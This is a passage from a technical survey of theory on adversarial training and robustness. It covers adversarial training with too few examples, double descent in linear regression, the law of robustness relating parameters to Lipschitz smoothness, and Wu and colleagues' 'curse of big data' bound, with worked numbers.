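A linear loss is an unusual way to score a classifier, so Min and colleagues also analysed a problem scored by the number of mistakes. Each input has a position, which is one of N whole numbers, and a height, which is μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones. The classifier sets a boundary height for each position. Training selects the boundary closest to zero among those that make the fewest mistakes under attack.

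Min and colleagues proved that the clean error is always zero if the attack budget ρ is below 2μ, and that it rises with every added training example if ρ is between 2μ and 1/2. If the training set contains a positive example at some position, the boundary there must drop to μ − ρ for the example to be classified correctly under attack. When ρ exceeds 2μ, this boundary is below −μ, so a negative input at the same position gets the wrong label. At positions without training examples, the boundary stays at zero, which is correct for both classes.

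With ten positions, the expected clean error rises from 5% after one example to 33% after ten, and approaches 50% with more. The robust error falls from 95% to 67% and then towards 50%, because a boundary at zero fails for both classes under attack. The attacker's budget in this theorem is also very large. The classes are only 2μ apart, so the attacker can turn a positive input into an exact copy of a negative one.

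The best evidence for a medium regime comes from a simulation that does not use the faulty formula. Min and colleagues trained a single threshold to separate two normal distributions with μ = σ = 1, again counting mistakes. The clean error fell with n (after the first three examples) for budgets up to 0.5, and rose for budgets above 1. For budgets between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell. They also trained support vector machines (linear classifiers that look for a wide margin) on two-dimensional data with class centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). As the budget increased, the clean test loss switched from falling with n to rising with n at a budget between 0.5 and 0.7, somewhat below the signal strength of 1.

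### Regression and the crowding explanation

Chen and colleagues also ran a regression experiment with one input, a true slope of 1 and label noise of variance 1. When the inputs came from a standard normal distribution, the gap widened with n across the tested range of 1 to 20 examples, even at a budget of 0.05. But it started from an extremely negative value. With one example, ordinary regression estimates the slope as y/x, which has infinite expected squared error because x can be very close to zero. Adversarial training avoids this by keeping the slope small. Much of the widening therefore comes from the ordinary model's error falling as examples are added. With unlimited data and a budget of 0.05, the robust slope is about 0.96 and the gap is only about 0.002.

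Another version used inputs equal to 1 plus a Poisson count with mean 5, so they were whole numbers averaging 6. The gap shrank as n grew for budgets up to 6 and widened for budgets of 7 or more. Chen and colleagues suggested that these results might differ from those for normal inputs because normal inputs get closer together as n grows, while distinct whole numbers stay at least 1 apart.

The size of the inputs explains the switch better. With unlimited data, the slope that minimizes the adversarial objective is zero once the budget exceeds the average of xy divided by the average of |y|. This threshold depends only on averages over the input distribution, not on the distance between neighbouring points. It is about 6.8 for the Poisson inputs and 0.89 for the normal ones. In similar experiments, Min and colleagues found that the robust model's own test loss began to rise with training set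 size at a budget between 4 and 7 for Poisson inputs and between 0.6 and 0.8 for normal ones.

### Double descent without an attacker

More data can also raise the test error of ordinary regression. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considered p independent normal inputs, one weight for each and labels with noise of variance σ². Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. When n is below p, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent finds the shortest. If β is the vector of true weights, the expected test error in excess of the noise is approximately

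(1 − n/p)‖β‖² + σ²n/(p − n) for n < p,

σ²p/(n − p) for n > p.

The term (1 − n/p)‖β‖² comes from directions the data have not covered, and it shrinks as examples are added. The term σ²n/(p − n) comes from fitting the noise, and it grows without limit as n approaches p. With p = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the excess error falls to 0.19 at 900 examples, rises to 1.0 at 990 and falls to 0.1 at 1,100.

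The peak occurs because, when n equals p, only one weight vector fits all the labels. By then, a new example lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover. The model can fit the noise in the new example's label only by using the small part of the input that is new, which requires very large weights. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) later derived the distribution of the test error at finite sample sizes, which makes it possible to check formally that the error rises. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reported similar rises in neural networks that learn to reproduce their inputs.

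A well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the training error. For the data described above, they proved that the best λ is pσ²/‖β‖² for every n, and that with this λ the expected test error never rises as examples are added. In the numerical example, λ is 10 and the excess error at 1,000 examples is about 0.095, whereas the unpenalised formula diverges there. Tuned penalties also reduced double descent in their neural network experiments. The guarantee does not hold for all data, and they constructed a counterexample in which the noise level depends on the input.

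### How these effects relate to smoothness

Nakkiran's peak has more in common with the curse of big data than the Yale results do. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is the length of its weight vector. In the example with p = 1,000, this length grows from about 1.0 at 900 examples to 3.3 at 999, because the model must fit every noisy label exactly. But this growth comes from a shortage of free parameters rather than from crowded inputs. Once the number of examples exceeds p, a linear model can no longer fit all the labels, and its weights shrink again.

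In the Yale classification models, the cap on the weights limits the Lipschitz constant, and a one-coordinate linear model cannot memorise individual labels. Under a strong attacker, the weight goes to zero as data accumulate, which makes the function smoother. Clean performance suffers because the training objective suppresses a useful input, not because the model has to fit noise.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) studied the two effects together in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. Double descent persists under adversarial training, and the position of the error peak depends on the perturbation budget. When n is below p, adversarial training lowers the clean error because it limits the size of the weights, much as a penalty does. When n is well above p, ordinary regression is already accurate, so limiting the weights only adds error.

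Whether more data raises error also depends on the loss. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, analysed Gaussian classes with the hinge loss, which is zero once a score is far enough on the correct side. In their calculations and simulations, clean and robust error both fell as n/d grew, and robust error approached the lowest possible value. They proved this convergence for Euclidean-norm attacks with budgets up to half the distance between the class centres.

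### Adversarial training with too few examples

Adversarial training can also raise robust error, but the known cases involve too little data. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) considered inputs in which one coordinate is r/2 or −r/2 and determines the label, while the other d − 1 coordinates are noise. The attacker changes only the informative coordinate, by less than r/2, so the correct label never changes. Clarysse and colleagues use the term "directed attacks" for attacks that concentrate on the information about the class.

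With fewer than d − 1 training points in d dimensions, the robust error of the linear classifier with the widest margin provably rises steadily as the attack budget used in training increases. Training against the attack amounts to moving every training point towards the true boundary before fitting, so the informative coordinate separates the classes less clearly. With few points in many dimensions, the noise coordinates also happen to separate the classes, so the classifier relies more on noise.

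The effect can be large. With 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples, noise of variance 1, r = 12 and a test budget of 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of about 2% for ordinary training and about 30% for adversarial training with the same budget. The attack changes the adversarially trained classifier's answers less often, but that classifier makes many more errors before the attack.

Experiments on images showed the same pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker could black out any 2 × 2 block of pixels. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the data, but a lower one on larger subsets. In experiments on photographs of land and water birds, the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. Stopping training early did not prevent the harm at small sample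 sizes.

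## The law of robustness: data, parameters and smoothness, 2020–2026

Random points in a high-dimensional space are far enough apart for a smooth function to fit any labels, but a network with too few parameters may be unable to represent that function. The law of robustness is a lower bound on the steepness of a network that fits the labels with too few parameters. The bound increases with the number of training examples n relative to the number of parameters p, so adding data without adding parameters raises it.

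### The two-layer conjecture

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, studied networks that output a weighted sum of m neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant and applies a fixed function called the activation, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The training inputs are n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of √(n/m), however large its weights.

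With one neuron per example, a smooth fit is easy. The neuron 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at the training input xᵢ and zero outside a small cap of the sphere around it. In high dimensions the caps of different examples do not overlap, so the sum of the neurons, each multiplied by its example's label, fits every label with a slope of at most 10.

A single neuron can also fit many examples, but its slope must be steeper. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if there are far fewer than d of them, the weight vector Σ yᵢxᵢ gives nearly the right answer at each one. The terms in this sum have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, so the vector's length, which is the neuron's slope, is about the square root of the number of examples. If m neurons share n examples equally, each needs a slope of about √(n/m). Bubeck and colleagues built a network this way but could guarantee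 only a slope of about n/m, times a logarithm, because several neurons can be active at the same input and their slopes add up.

A network needs about n/d neurons to fit n random labels on inputs with d coordinates, and the conjectured minimum slope at that size is √d. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 inputs of 3,072 coordinates each, that is 16 neurons and a minimum slope of about 55, ignoring constants. Fitting the same labels smoothly would take about 50,000 neurons.

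Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when n is about d. A network with m neurons responds to only m directions in the input space. Two random inputs are about √2 apart, but along m of the d directions they typically differ by only about √(2m/d). If their labels are opposite, the output must change by 2 over this shorter distance, which requires a slope of about √(2d/m). They also proved the conjecture for polynomial activations when n is about d to the power of the polynomial's degree. For neurons that square a weighted sum of the input, they proved a minimum slope at least as large as the conjectured one for any m. For other activations, including ReLU, they proved only that a common upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, calculated from the weights, is at least √(n/m). This upper bound can be large even when the function is smooth, so the conjecture remained open.

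They also tested it by training two-layer ReLU networks on random labels. They used the steepest slope at 1,000 fresh random inputs as a substitute for the Lipschitz constant. Across 906 results, with the number of examples n between 100 and 2,000 and the number of neurons m between about 10 and n, this slope rose roughly linearly with √(n/m). They then fixed n at 10,000 and varied the input dimension d from 10 to 5,000. The slope stayed roughly constant with 10,000 neurons but rose in proportion to √d with 10n/d neurons.

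This agrees with the conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because the conjecture is about the smoothest network that fits the labels, and training may find a steeper one. A sample of 1,000 random inputs can also miss the points where the network is steepest.

### The universal law

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke extended the law from two-layer networks to almost any model with p parameters. If the model's training error is at most σ² − ε, where σ² is the noise level, then its Lipschitz constant very likely satisfies

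L ≥ a · ε · √(nd/p),

where a stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, which gives √(n/m) again. A fit with a Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the labels.

The labels must be noisy, because otherwise a smooth function in the class might fit them perfectly.

The parameters must also be limited in size, and a small change in them must produce only a small change in the function. Without these limits, counting parameters would be meaningless, since a single real number has enough digits to encode every label in a dataset.

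The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. More precisely, there is a constant c such that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

for every t ≥ 0, where E f is the average value of f. With d = 1,000 and c = L = 1, at most 1.3% of inputs have a value more than 0.1 from the average, and at most about four in a billion have one more than 0.2 away.

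*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) lists examples of distributions that satisfy isoperimetry, including the uniform distributions on a sphere and on a solid cube, and the normal distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate. A smooth transformation of the inputs preserves isoperimetry, with a different c. So if a smooth function generates images from 50 normally distributed numbers, the images satisfy isoperimetry with d = 50, however many pixels they have.

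If some smooth score separates cats from cars, a collection of both cannot satisfy isoperimetry with a moderate c, because that score is far from constant across the collection. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allowed mixtures of several groups of inputs, each of which satisfies isoperimetry by itself. Wu and colleagues later removed the assumption, but their bound lacks the factor √d.

### Why the law holds

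The proof begins by showing that a function can fit below the noise level only if it correlates with the noise. Write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g(x) is the expected label at x and zᵢ is noise. The training error is then

(1/n) Σ zᵢ² − (2/n) Σ zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

The first term is close to σ², and the last cannot be negative. For the total to be at most σ² − ε, the middle term must subtract at least about ε. The true function g does not depend on the noise, so the average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero. The average of zᵢf(xᵢ) must therefore be at least about ε/2.

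A smooth function chosen without looking at the labels almost never achieves this. By isoperimetry, its values differ from their average by only about L/√d. The average itself contributes little, because the noise averages out. The rest is the mean of n independent terms of size about L/√d, so its standard deviation is about L/√(nd). The chance that this mean reaches ε/2 is roughly exp(−ndε²/L²), up to a constant in the exponent.

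Training chooses the function after seeing the labels, so the proof has to cover every function in the class. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of N functions fits the labels is at most N times the largest chance for any one of them. If each of p parameters has K distinguishable values, the class contains at most K^p distinguishable functions. A smooth fit is therefore very unlikely unless p log K is at least about ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

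For example, take 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.5 and L = 1. Then ndε²/L² is 250,000, so the class needs about e^250,000 functions before one of them is likely to fit. A 32-bit parameter can take K = 2^32 values, and ln K is about 22. Ignoring constants, the model therefore needs at least about 11,000 parameters. If a Lipschitz constant of 2 is acceptable, the minimum falls to about 2,800.

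### What the law implies about more data

With a fixed number of parameters, the minimum Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to √n, so 100 times more data raises it tenfold. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to n, the minimum stays the same. The table shows both cases for d = 1,000, with ε, the constant factor and the logarithmic factors all set to 1.

| Training examples | Minimum Lipschitz constant with 100 million parameters | Parameters that keep the minimum at 1 |
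|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| 1 million | 3.2 | 1 billion |
| 10 million | 10 | 10 billion |
| 100 million | 32 | 100 billion |

The rise in the middle column ends at about n = p. Peter proves that fitting below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, as Wu and colleagues had also noted. Once n is well above p, the network can no longer memorise the noise, and the law stops applying. The minimum therefore rises from about 1 when n = p/d to about √d when n = p. Nakkiran's linear regression behaves similarly, since its weights are largest when the number of examples matches the number of parameters and shrink as more examples are added.

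The n^(1/d) growth that Wu and colleagues found is different, because no number of parameters removes it. It is also far slower in high dimensions. Using 100 times more data raises n^(1/d) by about 0.5% when d = 1,000.

The law is a lower bound, so having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth network. For random data, Bubeck and Sellke constructed functions that reach the bound, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of parameters p between about n and nd. But training may not find these functions, and some kinds of model cannot represent them. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli on random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network with random weights. By the paper's measure of sensitivity, these models stay fragile however many parameters they have. Another kind of model, which approximates the training of a very wide network, becomes robust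 at about nd parameters.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real datasets in a discussion that they called highly speculative. The main difficulty was choosing the dimension d. They used a smaller effective dimension instead of the number of pixels, and cited estimates of slightly more than 10 for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But they warned that these estimates might be too low for this purpose, because isoperimetry also depends on how widely the data spread. For example, a sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r².

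For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then requires between 1 million and 10 million parameters. They compared this with adversarial training experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018), in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The predicted range overlaps the upper part of this observed range, and is a better estimate than the 60,000 parameters given by the traditional rule of one per example.

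ImageNet has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that its effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and concluded that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so they suggested that these networks might simply be too small to be robust on ImageNet.

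This conclusion depends almost entirely on which dimension is used. With the cited estimate of 40, a network needs about 560 million parameters, and some of those networks already had that many.

The estimates also set the constant in the law to 1, which the proofs do not justify. Peter's version of the theorem has explicit constants:

L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term for the chance of failure. Even with ε = c = 1, this bound exceeds 1 only if nd is more than 262,144 times Q. In the ImageNet estimate, nd and p are about equal. As with Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, the theorem establishes how the requirement grows but not how large it is for a particular dataset.

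Another problem is that Madry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images, with perturbations bounded in the maximum norm, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, smoothness and robust test error an open problem.

More and colleagues worked out part of this relation. They measured robust error as the largest squared error within a budget ρ, averaged over inputs. If a function with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of at most σ² − ε, its robust error on new data exceeds its robust training error by at least

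σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

For a noise level of 0.13, exact interpolation, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.12. For a steep function, the lower bound is negative and so gives no information. Adding parameters can make a smooth fit possible, but a smooth function that memorises noise still performs much better under attack on its training data than on new data.

### Two-layer networks with unlimited weights

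Bubeck and Sellke's proof needs a limit on the size of the parameters, but the original conjecture had none. For networks with three layers the limit is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that fit noisy data far more smoothly than the law would permit. The two-layer case was settled for ReLU in July 2026, apart from a logarithm, when Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that

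L ≥ a · ε · √( n / (m · log(Cmnd/ε)) ),

where a and C are constants. The result holds for any continuous activation made of straight pieces. With a million examples, 1,000 neurons and 1,000 dimensions, the logarithm lowers the bound from about 32 to about 6, ignoring constants.

Shmalo's proof counts distinct functions instead of distinct parameter settings. A two-layer ReLU network is linear except at its kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. Each neuron produces a kink along one hyperplane, the high-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet. Two neurons with huge weights can nearly cancel each other, so large weights do not imply a steep function. But kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, because most points on one hyperplane do not lie on any other. At such a point, the whole change in slope comes from a single kink. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope is at most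 L on each side, so the kink can change the slope by at most 2L.

Any two-layer ReLU network that computes a smooth function can be rewritten with bounded weights, so the counting argument works again. Only distinct kinks count toward the bound, so adding redundant neurons does not weaken it.

Shmalo also gave an explicit network with 2n neurons that fits any labels between −1 and 1 on n examples with a Lipschitz constant below 5, if the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. So the law is accurate up to the logarithmic factor when there are about one or two neurons per example.

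The proof does not extend to smooth activations, which have no kinks. Subtracting two almost identical smooth neurons and multiplying the difference by a huge number can produce a smooth function, so the function's smoothness does not limit the size of the weights. For these activations, Shmalo proved the conjecture only for very small networks, such as a single neuron with enough data.

### Inputs with heavier tails

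Isoperimetry requires large deviations to be as rare as they are for a normal distribution, which excludes some ordinary distributions. For example, it fails for every c if the coordinates are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its peak. Peter replaced isoperimetry with a weaker condition, under which the chance of a deviation t has to fall exponentially with t instead of t². The lower bound still holds with the same constant if Q is at most 61n.

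This restriction matters because the law is mainly of interest for networks with many more parameters than examples. Without it, Peter's bound is proportional to

ε · √d · n/(n + Q).

When Q is much larger than n, this bound reaches 1 at about Q = n√d instead of Q = nd, ignoring constants. If the weaker bound is accurate, a smooth fit in 1,000 dimensions could take about 32 parameters per example instead of 1,000. More data would also have a stronger effect at a fixed p, because the bound grows in proportion to n until n is close to Q. Peter found Laplace inputs for which the weaker bound is accurate up to a constant, but only when Q is more than about 270 million times n.

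The result applies to log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, if the variance in every direction is at most a constant times 1/d. Log-concave distributions include the normal and Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. Peter's bound for them was originally weaker by a factor of √(log d), which is about 2.8 for 3,072 coordinates. A 2026 proof of the KLS conjecture, a long-standing problem in convex geometry, removes this factor. Log-concave distributions have a single peak, so they poorly describe a dataset whose classes form separate clusters.

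### Distance to the decision boundary

Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that the Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing any decision. In Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, the labels fix the scale of the outputs, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score.

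Von Berg and colleagues therefore measured robustness by class stability, S, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to a different class. Rescaling the scores does not affect this distance. Their theorem covers a finite class of classifiers under isoperimetry, with p defined as the logarithm of the number of classifiers and at least as large as n. Suppose that a classifier's error rate on the training data is at least ε below the lowest error rate that any member of the class achieves on new data. Then very likely

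S < (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)),

where K is a constant, unless the right-hand side is below a floor of about √(c/d). At a fixed p, 100 times more data lowers this limit tenfold until it reaches the floor. A large average distance again requires about nd parameters.

This is a stronger conclusion than a large Lipschitz constant, which may come from one steep place far from any real input. Distances cannot be negative, so if their average is small, most inputs must be close to the boundary. The restriction to finite classes matters little in practice, because computers store each parameter with a limited number of bits.

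The proof fails for parameters that vary continuously because a tiny change in them can reverse every decision, as when w in the score w·tanh(x) changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Von Berg and colleagues handled this case with the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. That ratio guarantees only a minimum distance to the decision boundary, so it can be small even when the true distance is large.

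The experiments used networks of different widths, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons each. The estimated distance to the decision boundary was the smallest successful change to the input found by several attacks, measured in the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, average distance rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. The usual measures based on the size of the weights did not follow this pattern. Convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, also became more stable as they got wider.

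The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, since their stability at first fell with width. Von Berg and colleagues traced this to training time. The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Training keeps increasing the margin even after the answers are correct. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width as expected.

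These experiments support the prediction about parameters but do not test the one about data, because they varied only the width of the networks. The fully connected networks also classified CIFAR-10 poorly, with a test accuracy of about 50%. On MNIST, the theorem's limit on S is weak, because it is proportional to 1/ε, and ε cannot exceed the error rate of the best network in the class, which is very low.

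Another experiment used artificial, normally distributed inputs with 784 coordinates. At small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as on the image datasets. At larger variances, which correspond to a larger isoperimetry constant c, this pattern disappeared and the widest networks became less stable.

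## The "curse of big data" theorem, 2022–2023

The universal law of robustness allows a smooth fit to noisy labels if the model has enough parameters. In a 2023 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and colleagues proved that with enough data, no number of parameters makes a smooth fit possible. The paper gives two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits noisy data below the noise level. The parameter bound, of order √(n/p), applies to models with p parameters. The dimension bound, of order n^(1/d), applies to every function. The "curse of big data" refers to the dimension bound.

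### What the bounds assume

Both bounds assume n independent examples whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and they hold for any distribution of inputs within that ball. They also assume that the labels and the function's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the noise level σ² is positive, and the training error is at most σ² − ε. The table compares the bounds with the universal law of Bubeck and Sellke, leaving out constants and logarithms.

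| Lower bound on L | Inputs | Functions covered | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal law: ε√(nd/p) | Must satisfy isoperimetry | Models with p parameters of limited size | Euclidean |
| Parameter bound: ε√(n/p) | Any distribution on the ball | Models with p parameters of limited size | Any norm |
| Dimension bound: εn^(1/d) | Any distribution on the ball | All functions | Any norm |

Neither the parameter bound nor the dimension bound assumes isoperimetry, and the dimension bound also places no conditions on the model. The dimension bound does not depend on p, so it holds for networks of any size. It also holds for networks with huge weights, although three-layer networks of that kind can violate the universal law.

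### How much the parameter bound says

In full, the parameter bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class that fits below the noise level satisfies

L ≥ (ε/32) · √( n / (p · ln(36WJ/ε) + ln(2/δ)) ).

Here W is the diameter of the set of allowed parameter values, and J is the largest change in the function per unit change in the parameters.

The proof follows Bubeck and Sellke's except at one step. Under isoperimetry, the values of a smooth function differ from their average by only about L/√d. For an arbitrary distribution, Wu and colleagues could use only the fact that two points in the ball are at most 2 apart, so the function's values differ by at most 2L. Because the values can vary more, a smooth function is more likely to match the noise by chance, and the bound loses a factor of √d, which is about 32 in 1,000 dimensions.

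Fitting the data below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters. Substituting p = nε² into the parameter bound, ε√(n/p), gives 1. So, up to logarithmic factors, this bound never exceeds a constant when the model has enough parameters to memorise noise, whereas the universal law's bound reaches about √d.

Wu and colleagues suggested that about n parameters, instead of nd, may be enough for a smooth fit. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that a smaller model is enough, and data that satisfy isoperimetry still require nd parameters.

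Wu and colleagues also presented the parameter bound as a proof, for weights of limited size, of the conjecture about two-layer networks. But Bubeck and colleagues stated that conjecture in terms of the number of neurons, m, and Shmalo notes that their √(n/m) corresponds to √(nd/p). The parameter bound, √(n/p), is smaller by a factor of √d. For the same reason, it cannot be tight for random points on a sphere, although Wu and colleagues claimed it was, because a network with bounded weights that reached √(n/p) there would violate the universal law.

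### From fitting noise to a gap in error

The proof of the dimension bound starts from the fact that fitting below the noise level makes the training error at least ε lower than the population error, which is the expected error on new data. Wu and colleagues then show that smooth functions cannot have so large a gap once n is large.

To limit the gap they use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can match random signs. Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent coin tosses, each −1 or 1. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is

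R(F) = E [ sup (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the supremum runs over all functions f in F, and E averages over the coin tosses and the inputs. A class with only one function has complexity zero, because the coin tosses favour neither agreement nor disagreement with it. If the class contains the two constant functions 1 and −1, the better of the two matches whichever sign came up more often, and the complexity with 100 examples is about 0.08. A class that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

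By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in a class of this kind satisfies

population error − training error ≤ 2R(losses) + 4√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where R(losses) is the complexity of the squared errors (f(x) − y)². When f(x) and y lie between −1 and 1, the squared error changes at most four times as fast as f(x), so R(losses) is at most 4R(F). A gap of ε then requires

R(F) ≥ ε/8 − ½√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

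A class of functions can keep its training error a fixed amount below the noise level as the number of training samples, n, grows only if its Rademacher complexity stays above a fixed level.

### Why smooth functions have low complexity

The next step is to bound R(F) when F contains all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L. Wu and colleagues took the method from *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004), in which von Luxburg and Bousquet used such functions as classifiers and interpreted 1/L as the size of the margin.

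The method counts how many of these functions differ noticeably from one another. It covers the input space with N balls of radius η/(2L), so a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most η/2 between a ball's centre and its edge. If the function's value at one centre is known to a precision of about η, its value in a neighbouring ball can't differ much, which leaves only about two choices at that precision. Going from ball to ball gives about 2^N distinguishable functions, times the number of choices for the starting value.

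The number of balls, N, is at most (12L/η)^d by the covering-number bound in the proof. Doubling the allowed slope L can multiply N by 2^d, and the number of functions grows exponentially with N. The class of functions is enormous, but it is finite at each precision, and its size does not depend on n.

A bound known as Dudley's integral turns these counts into a bound on complexity by adding up the contributions from all precisions u:

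R(F) ≤ 2η + (4√2/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from η/4 to 4L,

where N(u) is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F within u. In three or more dimensions, ln N(u) rises so fast as u shrinks that the finest precisions dominate the integral. A very small η makes the integral large, and a large η makes the term 2η large. Wu and colleagues balance the two by setting η = 48L/n^(1/d), which gives

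R(F) ≤ K · L / n^(1/d).

The spacing of the data explains this rate. Evenly spread points are about n^(−1/d) apart, so a function with slope at most L can rise or fall by only about L·n^(−1/d) between neighbours. It can match random signs at all the points by adding a bump or dip of up to about that size at each one.

### The explicit inequality

Combining the lower and upper bounds on R(F) gives the dimension bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits below the noise level by ε satisfies

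L ≥ (n^(1/d)/K) · ( ε/8 − ½√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) ),

where

K = 96 + 96√(2 ln 2)/(d − 2) + (16√2 / n^(1/2 − 1/d)) · √(ln(n^(1/d)/3 + 1)).

The formula applies only when d is at least 3, and K is always above 96. For large n, the guaranteed minimum is about εn^(1/d)/(8K), so it exceeds 1 only when n is larger than (8K/ε)^d. Even for a function that fits coin-toss labels exactly, so that ε = 1, this threshold is about 4.8 billion examples in three dimensions and about 3 × 10^29 in ten.

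The same inequality also limits how far a smooth function can overfit. Solving for the training error gives

training error ≥ σ² − 8KL/n^(1/d) − 4√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

If L stays fixed while n grows, the right-hand side rises to σ², so a learner that keeps its function smooth gradually loses the ability to memorise noise. With more data, a learner must therefore either use a steeper function or accept a training error close to the noise level. The curse applies only to learners that keep fitting below that level.

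### Evenly spaced inputs and random ones

Wu and colleagues showed that the rate n^(1/d) is the best possible by describing a dataset that reaches it. The unit ball can hold n points that are all at least n^(−1/d) apart. Labels between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so for every pair of points, the label difference divided by the distance is at most 2n^(1/d).

Their function interpolates linearly between neighbouring points, so its slope can exceed all of these ratios. For example, if the label is −1 at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and 1 at (0, 0.1), the largest ratio is about 2, but the plane through the three values has a slope of 20. The Lipschitz extension theorem fixes the argument by providing another function that fits the same labels with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2n^(1/d).

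A larger difference is that somebody has to arrange this dataset, while the lower bound is about random samples. Random points leave large holes in some places and crowd together in others. There are about n²/2 pairs among n points, and the chance that a given pair lies within a distance t is roughly proportional to t^d. The expected number of pairs this close is therefore about n²t^d, ignoring constants, which reaches 1 when t is about n^(−2/d). *Revisiting Random Points* (2022) shows that for points drawn uniformly from a cube, the expected distance between the closest pair is at least of order n^(−2/d).

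If 1,000 points are placed at random on a line from 0 to 1, neighbors are typically about 0.001 apart, but the closest two are only about a millionth apart. If labels are assigned by coin toss, about half of the very close pairs have opposite labels. Fitting every label exactly then requires a slope of order n^(2/d) for n points in d dimensions, the square of the rate in the theorem.

A function can achieve a training error below the noise level without fitting the closest pairs of inputs. Suppose the fit leaves out every input that has a neighbour within a distance t, where t is a small multiple of n^(−1/d) chosen so that this excludes at most about 10% of inputs. The remaining inputs are more than t apart, so a function with a slope of at most 2/t fits all their labels. The labels at the excluded inputs are coin tosses that were not used to choose the function, so its average squared error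 there is at most about 2. The total training error is then at most about 0.2, far below the noise level of 1.

The table compares the two kinds of fit for random inputs in ten dimensions. Each coordinate is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, distance is measured in the maximum norm, and the figures leave out edge effects. The guaranteed minimum is the theorem's value for an exact fit, without the small term for chance.

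| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum slope | Slope sufficient to fit at least 90% of labels | Slope required to fit all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 10 | 28 |
| 100 million | 0.007 | 16 | 69 |

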